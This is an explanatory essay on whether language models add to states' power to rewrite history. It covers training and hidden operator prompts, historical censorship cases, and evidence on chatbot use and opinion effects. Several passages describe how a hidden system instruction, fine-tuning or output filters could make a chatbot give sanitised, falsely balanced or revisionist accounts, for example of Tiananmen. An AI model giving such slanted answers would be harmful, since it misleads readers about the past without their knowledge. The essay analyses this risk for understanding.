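# How language models affect the power of states to rewrite history

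## What the historical record is and how a chatbot answers questions about it

Many people now put questions about the past to chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary language. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Fairly few organisations build these models. Governments can regulate those organisations, publish some of the text that the models learn from, or build their own models. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry that whoever controls a model's training could, in principle, favour a preferred account of the past or suppress inconvenient facts. States could do this long before chatbots existed, by censoring books, closing archives and taking down websites, and it is an open question whether language models make it easier.

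### Four things a state can alter

The historical record is the surviving evidence of the past together with the published accounts based on it. A state can change what people are able to learn about the past in several ways. It can destroy or doctor evidence, such as letters, photographs, hospital ledgers and graves. It can interfere with the archives and databases that hold the evidence, for instance by closing a reading room or dropping an entry from a catalogue. It can change published accounts such as textbooks, newspapers and encyclopedias. It can also influence what the public believes, through ceremonies, school examinations and official silence. Public belief is not part of the record, and a country may have a full archive while its population has never heard of what is in it.

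This division roughly follows *Silencing the past*, in which the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (2015) located silences at four moments: the making of sources, of archives and of narratives, and a last moment of "retrospective significance", when people settle what mattered. Trouillot warned that the moments overlap in practice, but distinguishing them still helps because each kind of silence needs a different remedy. A historian can fill a gap in the published accounts from archived papers, but not if someone has burnt them.

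A chatbot's answer is an account of the past, much like a short encyclopedia entry written for one reader, and changing it does not alter the documents in any archive. *Towards erasure studies* (Fredrikzon and Haffenden, 2023) reserves the word "erasure" for the physical removal of material and suggests "silencing" for cases where a subject only loses space and attention. On that usage, a chatbot's omission of a massacre would count as silencing.

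### Rewriting, revision, neglect and secrecy

Rewriting history means changing what people can learn about the past to serve those in power. Fredrikzon and Haffenden reproduce a familiar example, an 1897 group photograph of a Russian revolutionary union. After Stalin's purges, retouchers airbrushed out Alexander Malchenko, a member who had been discredited.

Ortu and colleagues call this "revisionism", which can be confusing because historians also use the word for their ordinary work. In 2003 James McPherson, then president of the American Historical Association, called revision "the lifeblood of historical scholarship", because interpretations change when historians find new evidence or ask new questions of old evidence. For example, the conventional death toll for the American Civil War was 618,000. In *New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records*, Barceló, Jensen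 and colleagues (2024) used the newly released full set of individual census returns, which anyone who doubts their result can check, and estimated 698,000 deaths. An earlier estimate from a 1% sample was about 750,000.

Records also disappear through neglect, even when the loss serves nobody's version of events. NASA's *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings* describes a search for the backup tapes of the first moonwalk, which held a sharper picture than television viewers saw in 1969. The tapes no longer exist, because staff either reused them during a tape shortage in the early 1980s or threw them out because of cost, according to the copy of the report that SpaceRef published in 2009.

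Under lawful secrecy, a state withholds a record and acknowledges doing so. In March 2025 the US National Archives (2025) released more than 80,000 pages of previously classified records on the assassination of President Kennedy. Some documents stayed closed, and ODNI's *Previously-Classified President John F. Kennedy Assassination Collection Records Now Released*, a notice from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, cited court seals, grand jury secrecy and a section of the tax code as the grounds. These documents survive, the public knows that they exist, and a court can unseal them. Legality alone would be a poor test of whether a state is rewriting history, since a state can also pass a law that orders a falsehood.

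These distinctions also apply to chatbots, but a model can give a wrong answer because it was trained on too little text about a subject, which is closer to neglect, or because it made something up. A wrong answer is therefore not enough to show rewriting. There should also be some sign of purpose, such as a regulation, a leaked instruction, or errors that consistently favor the same view on subjects a government cares about.

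### How a chatbot produces an answer

The question "What happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" has a short answer, which draws on the timeline in AsiaOne's *From reform hopes to brutal crackdown* (2026). From mid-April 1989, students and then much larger crowds gathered in Tiananmen Square to call for democracy and reform. In the early hours of 4 June the army sent in tanks and armoured vehicles, cleared the square by dawn, and fired on unarmed civilians. A government spokesman put the known dead at about 300, most of them soldiers. But China has never published a full toll, and rights groups and witnesses say it could run into the thousands.

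The 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is still taboo in China, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan presses China to confront Tiananmen past* (2026) reported on the 37th anniversary. A question about it is useful for tracing how a chatbot produces an answer, because the Chinese state has a clear interest in what the chatbot says.

A chatbot's answer to a question about history begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a developer runs the model over a vast collection of text. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. After each prediction, the program slightly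 adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the penalty smaller.

Suppose the collection held a thousand passages that open with the army entering Beijing on that date. Nine hundred go on to describe shooting, and a hundred go on to describe the restoration of order. The lowest total penalty comes from giving the two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. So pretraining pulls a model towards the proportions in its text, whether or not the commoner version is the true one. (The numbers are invented, and real models also pick up which version goes with which language and which kind of source. The same question in Chinese and in English may draw on different text.)

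The developer has the most direct control at this stage, since it chooses and filters the collection. But anyone who publishes or deletes text in bulk changes what there is to collect. That includes a government with state-coordinated media, meaning news text that it has scripted or selected for publication. Such a government has the most influence in a data void, a topic on which reliable text is so scarce that poor sources dominate. Some languages have far less text than others. *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that English accounts for about 20% of web content and Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, for 0.12%.

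After pretraining, a model continues text, and it may follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, teaches it to answer. The developer trains it on sample questions with good replies, or collects ratings of competing replies and trains it to favour the higher-rated ones. Both methods change the weights set in pretraining. Examples about June 1989 could teach the model to give the full account or, equally, could teach it refusal, in which the model itself declines to answer, or substitution, in which it gives a fluent but altered account instead of the documented one.

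The developer controls how a model is fine-tuned, as does any government whose rules the developer has to follow. But anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. A ministry could retrain one to favor its account of an event, and a university abroad could retrain its own copy to favor a competing account.

When somebody finally types the question, the model does not receive it alone. The operator, the company or agency that runs the chatbot, places its own instructions in front of it, usually where the user cannot see them. If *s* stands for those instructions, *q* for the question and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the successive tokens of the answer, the probability of a particular answer is

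P(answer) = P(*a*₁ | *s*, *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *s*, *q*, *a*₁) × P(*a*₃ | *s*, *q*, *a*₁, *a*₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Because *s* appears in every factor, adding a line of instructions can shift the whole answer without retraining. Even if another company built the model, an operator could tell it to describe June 1989 as a period of turmoil that the government resolved, then remove that line the next morning.

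The program normally picks each token at random, favoring the more probable ones, so the same question can get a differently worded reply each time. The reply also depends on what the user has already written. Ulloa and colleagues see this as a profound difference between language models and newspapers or television, which send the same text to everyone.

Blocking means that a filter outside the model stops a question, a search or an answer. Many operators add such filters. One program may check the question against a list of phrases before the model receives it, and another may scan the reply and remove it, sometimes while the user is still reading. Blocking can look just like a refusal on the screen, but the model may still be able to give a full account of 1989, which a person can then get by running the same model without the filter. The operator sets these filters, though a network provider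 or a national censor can add others between the operator and the user.

Some chatbots also search the web before they answer. The program sends out a query, copies passages from the pages it finds, and adds them to the model's input. The answer to the Beijing question then depends partly on which pages rank highly that day. This gives influence over the answer to search companies, publishers, and states that block websites or flood the web with their own, even if the model's weights haven't changed for a year.

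Whichever of these routes a substitution takes, it can be crude or slight. Ortu and colleagues sort answers that stray from the factual account into four grades. For the Beijing question they would look something like this:

- Fully revisionist: the answer presents the false version as fact, for example that the troops killed no civilians.
- Sanitised: the answer mentions the event but leaves out or softens its core, for example that the authorities brought a period of unrest to an end.
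- Falsely balanced: the answer sets the killing of civilians and a denial of it side by side, as two equally sound interpretations.
- Mostly factual: the answer admits that soldiers shot civilians, with some hedging or minor errors.

A sanitised answer may not contain a single false sentence, so checking it line by line can turn up nothing.

### The argument

The idea that software might tailor the past to the reader is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 the historian Glenn Tiffert, who had found articles missing from Chinese journal databases, warned that older forms of censorship might soon give way to "an individuated, dynamic model of information control powered by adaptive algorithms". Rebecca Tushnet quotes the passage in a 2020 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. For chatbots, the argument can take this form:

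1. Many people learn about the past from model answers without checking them.
2. A state can change those answers.
3. Doing so is cheaper, wider in reach, harder to see or harder to undo than altering archives and books.
4. Other sources do not correct the change.

Conclusion: language models add to the power of states over history.

The argument depends on all four premises. If people check what a chatbot tells them, an altered answer misleads few of them. If a state cannot reliably change the answers the way it wants, it gains nothing from chatbots' popularity. If changing the answers has no advantage over the older methods, chatbots are one more channel for the state to police and may even be a burden. And if newspapers, libraries or rival models correct the error, the effect is short-lived.

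Each premise is also a matter of degree and can hold in one country but not in another. A government may have firm control over the chatbots its own citizens use and hardly any over those used abroad. A model can also tell a reader about events that local schoolbooks omit, which would count against the conclusion, so "add" refers to the net effect.

### Four measures

The comparison with archives and books uses four measures.

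Cost is what the state has to spend to make an alteration and keep it in place: money, staff, time, and the effort of forcing others to go along. A change that is easy to make once may have a high total cost if officials must repeat it with every new version of a model.

Reach is how many people get the altered account instead of the documented one, and where they live. Cutting a passage from a national textbook affects a generation of pupils in one country, whereas altering a model can affect people in every country where it is used.

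Visibility is how easily someone outside the state can discover an alteration. Fredrikzon and Haffenden cite the media scholar Cornelia Vismann's remark that people can discover a lost file only if something hints that it is missing. A printed book offers such hints because its pages are numbered and other libraries may hold the uncut edition, but a chatbot's reply has no master copy to compare it with.

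Reversibility is how fully and how soon other people can restore the documented account against the state's wishes. It does not include the state's ability to undo its own work. An official can delete a hidden instruction in a minute, but users can neither see nor delete it, though they may be able to switch to another chatbot. Reversibility is zero for a burnt document with no copy. Beliefs make reversibility harder to measure, because a reader who learned the altered version may still believe it long after the operator has corrected the answer.

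## How states have erased and altered records without chatbots

Altering archives and books has become much easier, which matters when comparing it with altering a chatbot's answers. To change an encyclopedia in the 1950s, a Soviet publisher had to post replacement pages to everyone who owned it. Sixty years later, somebody editing two Chinese databases could remove the same articles for readers in Beijing and Michigan at once.

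### Missing articles in Chinese law journals

The historian Glenn Tiffert discovered the database edits by accident. He was about to throw away paper copies of some Chinese journal articles from the 1950s because his library paid a great deal for databases that supposedly held them. On a hunch, he checked the databases first, according to Graeme Smith, a China scholar who wrote up a podcast conversation with Tiffert for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

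Tiffert then compared printed issues of *Political-Legal Research* and *Law Science*, the two dominant academic law journals of 1950s China, with the online versions. The online versions lacked 63 articles published from 1956 to 1958. According to Rebecca Tushnet's review for Jotwell, the missing articles made up more than 8% of the articles and 11% of the pages, so they were longer than average.

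The same 63 articles were missing from both databases that offered the journals: China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), China's leading repository of academic articles, and the government-sponsored National Social Sciences Database. Careless scanning is unlikely to be the cause, because if each database had lost 8% of its articles at random, the two would have had only about five missing articles in common. *China's Cover-Up*, History News Network's excerpt from a Foreign Affairs essay, reports that both databases had carried the articles for a long time before they disappeared. Tiffert could not establish when they disappeared, and he had to infer the censors' rules from the gaps. Bland (2017) reported in *China rewrites history with new censorship drive* that neither database responded to the Financial Times's request for comment.

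Most of the missing articles took one side in a debate about law. In the Hundred Flowers Movement of 1956 and 1957, Mao encouraged people to criticize the Party, and legal scholars used the journals to debate judicial independence and the presumption of innocence. The Party then turned on its critics and labelled more than half a million people "rightists". In the printed issues, denunciations replace the debate.

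Censors almost always removed articles by certain authors, especially those who had come under Western influence and fallen foul of the Party. The most heavily censored was the jurist Yang Zhaolong, who received a prison sentence of about twelve years, according to a JSTOR Daily summary reposted as beSpacific's *On The Fragility of Our Knowledge Base*. The phrase "rightist elements" also seemed to prompt deletion, which suggests that censors removed some of the denunciations too. Someone reading the journals online would then learn little about what these scholars had proposed or what the Party did to them for it.

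Tushnet found it striking that the state had bothered with such an obscure corner of legal history. The Washington Post column *China's odious manipulation of history is infecting the West* (Pomfret, 2017) suggests it did so because the old journal issues show Chinese jurists raising questions that China has still not resolved, about an independent judiciary and the presumption of innocence, in the country's leading law journals. Xi Jinping has also campaigned against "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts that dwell on its past mistakes.

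Users of the databases had almost no way to notice the cuts. The online tables of contents did not show that anything was missing. One database kept the original page numbers, so a very careful reader might have noticed a gap, but the other had no page numbers.

Foreign libraries ended up with the altered version because few had another. Complete print runs are rare outside China, and the volumes are fragile and often kept in off-site storage. Libraries short of money have moved to online subscriptions, which don't give them their own copies. Readers open each article from the provider's server, so an edit made in China changed what an American university offered its students without the university doing anything.

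A library that still had the printed issues could scan and post them online, but US copyright in foreign works can last 95 years, so an issue from 1956 could be protected until 2051. Tushnet thinks there is a strong case that fair use, an exception to US copyright, would permit such a collection. She still expects fear of a lawsuit to deter many archives, especially at universities that hope to attract fee-paying students from China.

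Deleting an article takes "a few keystrokes", as Tiffert told Bland, whereas a censor of printed journals had to go to the shelves. Choosing what to delete must have taken more work, since somebody had to go through sixty-year-old law journals and pick out the objectionable pieces. Tiffert built a program to test whether software could make the same choices, and he reported a success rate of 95%. Only about 8% of the articles were missing, so a program that kept every article would have been right about 92% of the time. If "success" means overall accuracy, his program did only about three percentage points better. Even so, checking a program's shortlist is much quicker than reading everything.

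*Studies in Law*, an influential legal journal, also lacked 87% of its pages for 1978 and 1979, when China was rebuilding its legal system after Mao's death. *People's Judicature*, the courts' official publication, lacked whole issues. Timothy Cheek of the University of British Columbia found cuts inside articles by the scholar Yu Jianrong, which are harder to spot than a missing article. Researchers can usually find such changes only if an older copy survives and someone thinks to compare it, so nobody knows how many they have missed.

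### The Beria pages of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia

Changing a reference book was much clumsier when every reader had a copy. The fifth volume of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* had an entry on Lavrenti Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, that called him a great son of the Georgian people. By July 1953, four months after Stalin's death, Beria had become an enemy of the state, but subscribers already had the volume.

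Subscribers to the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* received a letter early in 1954, according to Abraham Brumberg, who edited a US government journal about communism. In the letter, as quoted by Time magazine, the State Scientific Publishing House "recommends" that they use scissors or a razor blade to remove pages 21 to 24 and the portrait of Beria. The publisher enclosed replacement pages. A translation in iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial* also includes an instruction to leave a margin for pasting in the new pages. The replacement had to cover the same part of the alphabet, so the entry on the Bering Sea grew about tenfold and came with at least four photographs.

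The letter showed every subscriber exactly which pages had become embarrassing, and *Time* described it to American readers about a week after it arrived. The publisher also had to rely on subscribers to cut out the pages. The Los Angeles Times described the letter as an order in a 1991 report, *When Facts Become Fiction*, and a Soviet citizen in 1954 may well have taken it as one, but a library in London or New York had no reason to obey. Owners who left the volume alone still had the original entry, and even those who complied had a book with a visible repair.

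A state can remove events from the record more quietly by leaving them out of a new edition. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (1982) that the edition of the official encyclopedia that went to press that year did not mention Stalin's mass purges, although his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, had denounced them in 1956. This method doesn't require a letter to owners of the old edition, but readers who still have that edition can compare it with the new one.

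Decades of this also left the encyclopedia's publishers unsure what was true. As late as 1989, Party ideologues were pressing them for entries that glorified Lenin. After that pressure lifted, the publishers told the Los Angeles Times, "We want to tell the truth, but we don't know where it lies anymore."

### Articles and judgments that users saw disappear

People sometimes notice online deletions and get them reversed. In 2017 China's press regulator threatened to cut off access to all of Cambridge University Press's journals. In response, the publisher removed 315 articles and reviews from the version of *The China Quarterly* that it offered in China. Some dated back to the 1960s, and they covered subjects such as the famine after the Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen crackdown. The publisher had not consulted the journal's editors or authors. When the news came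 out, academics organised open letters and petitions, and the publisher restored everything within days.

The regulator had far less control over this journal than over the law journals. The publisher was outside China and needed its authors' goodwill, and readers outside China still had the full journal for comparison. Wong and Kwong used the list of blocked items as evidence in *Academic Censorship in China* (2019), comparing those items with articles on similar themes that the censors had left alone.

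But other publishers accepted similar demands. Tiffert (2020) reported in *Compromising the Knowledge Economy* that Springer Nature was still withholding more than a thousand of its titles from Chinese subscribers. Another large publisher, Taylor & Francis, left entire journals out of the packages it sold in China.

Chinese court records are a larger example, and the state had published them. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court required courts across the country to post most of their decisions on a website called China Judgements Online. By June 2023 the courts had posted 141 million decisions. Officials cited the site as proof of an open legal system, and its front page displayed a running total.

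In the summer of 2021, social media users in China noticed that whole categories of judgments had vanished from the site. These included death sentences, state security cases and cases of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge the authorities sometimes use against peaceful dissidents. Some posts that pointed this out also vanished.

Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) measured the loss in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*. They searched the site in August 2020 and again in July 2021, and counted the criminal judgments available for each year from 2013 to 2018. Courts add cases every day, so the totals for past years should stay level or rise. Instead, the count fell by 633,153, or 9%. This is a net figure, so if courts posted any older cases between the two searches, they deleted more than 633,153.

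The researchers also had their own copy of the 42 million cases made public between January 2014 and September 2018, so they could study which kinds of case had been removed. They concluded that court officials had often acted piecemeal, in response to particular concerns. Some deletions protected the image of the courts at home or abroad, or their relations with other parts of the Party-State. Others hid evidence of social problems or details that might inspire copycat crimes. A few sensitive cases could lead officials to remove every case involving the same crime, most of them routine. The researchers call this pattern "sensitivity contagion".

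Courts also remove some judgments for more innocent reasons, such as correcting errors or protecting the privacy of the people named. Chinese commentators have cited harm to businesses and new data security laws as other reasons, and commercial firms offer to get a client's judgments taken down for a fee. The court's published rules mention removal only as a step towards posting a corrected version, so the mass deletions have no public explanation. This makes them harder to classify than the law journals. Liebman and colleagues argue that the removals together produce a more flattering account of the courts, Chinese society and the state, though they do not describe a single plan to falsify the past.

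Courts have also posted far fewer new judgments. The steepest fall is in administrative cases, in which people sue the government. In October 2023 the site held 556,353 such cases decided in 2019 and 854 decided in 2022. Between the same two years, the number of criminal judgments on the site fell from about 1.48 million to 177,350. Courts often post judgments a few months late, but that delay is too short to explain drops this large.

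The researchers copied only judgments posted online by September 2018, so their collection cannot restore those that courts posted later and then deleted, or never posted. Messingschlager (2026), a historian writing about shrinking access to Chinese sources, argues that the remaining sources favour research on strategic questions and make everyday government harder to observe. Most of the judgments that disappeared came from routine criminal cases, which are good evidence of everyday government.

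In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023), Tiffert described both the court and journal deletions as tampering that is invisible to users or difficult to detect. But the court deletions are easier to notice, because lawyers who use the site every day can see that a whole category of crime has gone. The journal cuts escaped notice until one scholar compared the online journals with the printed copies. Tiffert also reported that CNKI would suspend full-text downloads of dissertations, patents and conference proceedings from April 2023. He speculated that the authorities wanted to stop researchers from using such databases to document censorship.

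### Displays and data in the United States

The US federal government has announced much of what it is changing. On 27 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14253, "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History". The order alleges "a concerted and widespread effort" over the previous decade to rewrite history by replacing facts with ideology. It instructs the Interior Department, which runs the national parks, to ensure that its monuments and displays do not "inappropriately disparage Americans past or living" and that they focus on the nation's achievements. It also directs the department to look for and reinstate monuments that officials had removed or changed for ideological reasons since January 2020.

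The department passed the instruction to the parks, which put up signs asking visitors to report material negative about Americans. Kip Currier, who writes a blog on ethics, called the directives "censorious" and argued that history belongs to everyone, not to whichever administration is in office. The administration argues that earlier officials had already politicised the displays, and that public sites should give visitors reasons for pride. Neither side objects to revising history in light of new evidence. But the order's test for a display is whether it disparages Americans, so an accurate panel can fail.

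The best-known removal took place in January 2026, when the National Park Service took down panels about slavery at the President's House site in Philadelphia, where George Washington lived as president and held nine people in slavery. The city sued, and the government argued that it was entitled to choose its own message on its own property. In February a federal judge, Cynthia Rufe, ordered the government to restore the displays while the case continued, and the government appealed. The panels were still in storage, so putting them back required only hours of work once someone had the power to order it.

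The dispute over the Smithsonian Institution, which runs the main national museums, is as much about influencing what the museums present as about removing material. Under the executive order, the vice president, who sits on the Smithsonian's governing board, is to seek to remove "improper ideology" from its museums. In August 2025 the White House began reviewing exhibitions at eight of them and said it wanted to remove divisive or partisan narratives before the country's 250th anniversary. The American Historical Association had already objected that the order misrepresented the museums' work.

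In July 2025 the National Museum of American History took down a placard that mentioned Trump's two impeachments. The Washington Post reported the removal within weeks. The Smithsonian denied that it had acted under pressure from the administration and said the placard had not met its standards for presentation. In August it put up a revised text that again covered both impeachments. The removal lasted only a few weeks because visitors and staff could see the change and a newspaper could report it.

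Ending a data series is harder to undo. In May 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather agency, stopped updating its database of disasters that each caused at least a billion dollars in damage, citing changes in priorities and staffing. It left the figures for 1980 to 2024 online, so nobody lost existing evidence, and an outside group later took over the work. Where nobody else can collect the figures, the gap is permanent, because a court cannot order an agency to recover measurements it never made.

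### Booksellers in Hong Kong

A state can also target the people who supply accounts of the past instead of altering existing texts. Causeway Bay Books, a Hong Kong shop, sold books banned in the rest of China. In 2015 five of its owners and employees were abducted and turned up in police custody on the mainland. Tiffert reports that Hong Kong's publishing of such books then withered because the work was no longer safe.

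The abductions prevented more such books from being published and other shops from stocking them, without anyone having to find and destroy the copies already sold. Publicity helped because the case could frighten other publishers only if they heard about it. In the law journals, by contrast, exposure would have defeated the purpose. A state therefore benefits from low visibility when it wants to deceive readers, but not when it wants to intimidate authors.

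The publicity strained China's relations with Sweden, because one of the five, Gui Minhai, was a Swedish citizen. In 2019 Sweden's culture minister presented him with a literary prize in his absence, and China responded by cancelling trade delegations and denying visas to journalists.

The National Security Law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020 extended the threat, since it is written to apply to anyone in the world. Tiffert told the US commission in 2023 that ordinary university teaching about Chinese history could count as a crime under the law. Prosecutors had not yet used it that way, but he said a pro-Beijing newspaper in Hong Kong had denounced a historian by name as a traitor. The historian, who was based in Hong Kong and had once taught a popular American course on the 1989 protests, was visiting the United States at the time.

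### The cases compared

Chatbots are more fairly compared with edited databases than with the Soviet encyclopedia, because almost any digital method looks cheap and discreet next to the encyclopedia. A state can already edit a database with a few keystrokes, at low cost and with little risk of discovery, and the changes reach readers abroad. Language models add to that power only if they improve on database editing.

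These older methods have limits. Cutting articles from a database leaves a gap without supplying a new account, and few people read law journals from the 1950s, although scholars on several continents used the two Chinese databases. A gap in a database can also become a gap in the text that a model learns from. The table may make the older methods look easier to detect than they are, since it can only include alterations that somebody caught.

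| Case | Cost to the state | Reach | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet encyclopedia, 1954 | Printing and posting new pages to all subscribers | Owners who made the replacement, and their readers | High: the letter listed the pages | High wherever an owner kept the old pages |
| Chinese law journals, found by 2017 | Low for deletion, higher for selection | Users of two databases, in China and abroad | Very low: one historian noticed by chance | Partial: printed issues survive, but few complete runs exist outside China |
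| *The China Quarterly*, 2017 | A threat to the publisher's access to the market | Subscribers in China | High once the news broke | Full, within days |
| Chinese court judgments, 2020–21 | Low for deletion, with some loss of the courts' reputation for openness | Users of the site, in China and abroad | Medium: missing categories are obvious, single cases are not | Partial: outside researchers hold cases published up to September 2018 |
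| US displays and data, since March 2025 | Staff time, lawsuits and bad publicity | Visitors to parks and museums, and users of the data | High: a public order and press coverage | High for stored panels, low for data that nobody collected |
| Hong Kong booksellers, 2015 | A police operation and a quarrel with Sweden | Readers of books banned on the mainland | High, and useful as a deterrent | High for books already sold, very low for books never written |

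## How far people rely on chatbots to learn about the past

The first premise of the argument is that many people learn about the past from chatbots' answers without checking them. Chatbots have a much bigger audience than the 1950s law journals that censors cut, which few people ever opened. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. But that total includes people who ask about other things, such as recipes, so assessing the premise also requires evidence of what users ask and what they do with the answers.

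### How much chatbot use concerns history

The best evidence on what people ask chatbots comes from OpenAI's records. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. The sample held about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Over about a year, the share of use devoted to seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Practical guidance made up about another 29%. Tutoring, which falls in that category, accounted for about 10% of all messages, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

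None of these categories separates history from other subjects, and nobody seems to have published a share for it. A rough calculation still gives an idea of the scale. By July 2025, users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. If 24% of them sought information, that is 600 million a day. If one in a hundred of those concerned the past, people were asking ChatGPT six million questions about history every day. (The one in a hundred is only an illustration, and the true share could be several times higher or lower.)

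For comparison, people viewed Wikipedia pages 12.4 billion times in May 2026, or 400 million times a day across all languages, according to Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026), a white paper on how AI companies use the encyclopedia. A message is not equivalent to a page view, since it may take several messages to learn what one article covers. Even so, people now use ChatGPT to look things up on a scale comparable to Wikipedia.

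Nearly half of the messages adults send to ChatGPT come from people under 26, according to Shaped by AI's *How People Use ChatGPT*. Because so many of the messages involve tutoring, a fair number are probably about history homework.

### Whether people open the sources

Many people who never open a chatbot still read answers written by language models, because Google now puts them at the top of its search results. Google made these AI Overviews standard for American users in May 2024 and extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025 (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*). Each overview links to a few of its sources, so readers can check one with a single click.

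Few people click the links in Google's AI summaries. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center found that only 1% of Google searches led to such a click, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Audits cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that summaries appear on about 18% of searches, so even if Pew's 1% is a share of all searches, people followed a link from at most about one summary in eighteen. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also describe a two-week field experiment with 1,000 people in which the summaries, called AI Overviews, substantially reduced clicks on the ordinary links below them.

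These figures show that few readers click the links in a summary, which is the most convenient way to check it. This does not prove that the rest believed what they read, since some may have known the answer already, looked it up elsewhere, or asked something too trivial to check. The figures are also not specific to history.

### Wikipedia's falling traffic

People are visiting Wikipedia less, as would be expected if they now get their facts from AI answers. Human views of the site fell by about 8% in 2025 and by 11.7% in the first five months of 2026, according to Open Future. The May 2026 figure was the lowest for any month since the current records began in 2015. Search engines supplied 48% of human traffic in 2022 and 36% in 2025.

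The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, attributes much of the loss to chatbots and AI search summaries, many of which draw on Wikipedia's own articles. In its draft annual plan, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) called the fall a structural shift, not a temporary one. Not everybody at Wikipedia accepts that AI is the main cause. In January 2026 The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, published an analysis that put the loss at 1.1 billion visits a month between 2022 and 2025, or 23%. The analysis questioned the "convenient explanation" of AI summaries and attributed the loss to a generational change, with younger people scrolling through fragments and not reading articles at all.

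Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tried to isolate the effect of AI Overviews by comparing about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German articles on the same subjects, before and after Google switched on the summaries in the United States. Most German Wikipedia readers live in Europe, where Google had not yet made the summaries standard. The English articles averaged 4,222 visits a month from search engines before the change and 3,559 after it, so they kept 84.3% of their search traffic. The German ones went from 624 to 557 and kept 89.2%. The ratio of those percentages is about 0.945, so English traffic fell about 5.5% relative to German traffic. A similar comparison with French gave 4.8%. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

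That estimate partly supports both sides. AI Overviews took readers from Wikipedia, but German articles lost nearly 11% of their search visits even without them. Some of that decline may be seasonal, because the study compares December to April with May to December. A loss of 100 million visits a month is also only about a tenth of the total in The Signpost. On the other hand, the estimate covers one language and the first eight months of one product, and it leaves out people who went straight to a chatbot. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison language. With Japanese articles the gap was 16.5%, though the researchers treat that figure only as evidence of the effect's direction. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes how the study measures referrals.

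Another study, by Lyu and colleagues, gives some evidence about chatbots themselves. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report its finding that, after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, popular new Wikipedia articles lost more views if they resembled what ChatGPT would produce. A general loss of interest in reading would not easily explain that difference.

No one has shown that chatbots and AI summaries are the public's *main* way of learning about the past. No published figure compares them with schools, television, films, books or family as sources of history, and Wikipedia still gets billions of human visits a month. AI answers are probably at least one of the main sources for students in countries where ChatGPT is widely available, but the evidence is indirect. The claim is also unproven for mainland China, where the state has the strongest control over chatbots, because none of the figures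 above covers Chinese chatbots. Wikipedia is also the wrong comparison there. According to a Pew Research Center article for Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, the authorities have blocked the site since April 2019, while Baidu Baike, a similar Chinese site, remains available.

The first premise requires only that many people read chatbots' answers without checking them, not that chatbots be the main way people learn about the past. It is very likely true, because people ask chatbots hundreds of millions of factual questions a day and rarely click on the sources.

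### What readers take from an AI summary

An altered answer matters only if it affects the reader. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with 1,912 people chosen to resemble the US population. Each person read about two events that most Americans know little about. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front, which led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies.

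The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of a summary. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of liberal or conservative answers to survey questions about politics. All the summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing and emphasis.

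After each summary, people gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 |

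(The researchers calculated the differences before rounding the averages.)

All three differences are statistically significant but small. A shift of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving by one point and the rest not moving. The default summaries leaned liberal even though the model was not told to slant them, probably because of its training text and fine-tuning. The gap between the two deliberately slanted versions was 0.31 points, equivalent to about one reader in three moving by one point. This gap is more relevant to a state, because whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can choose either slant.

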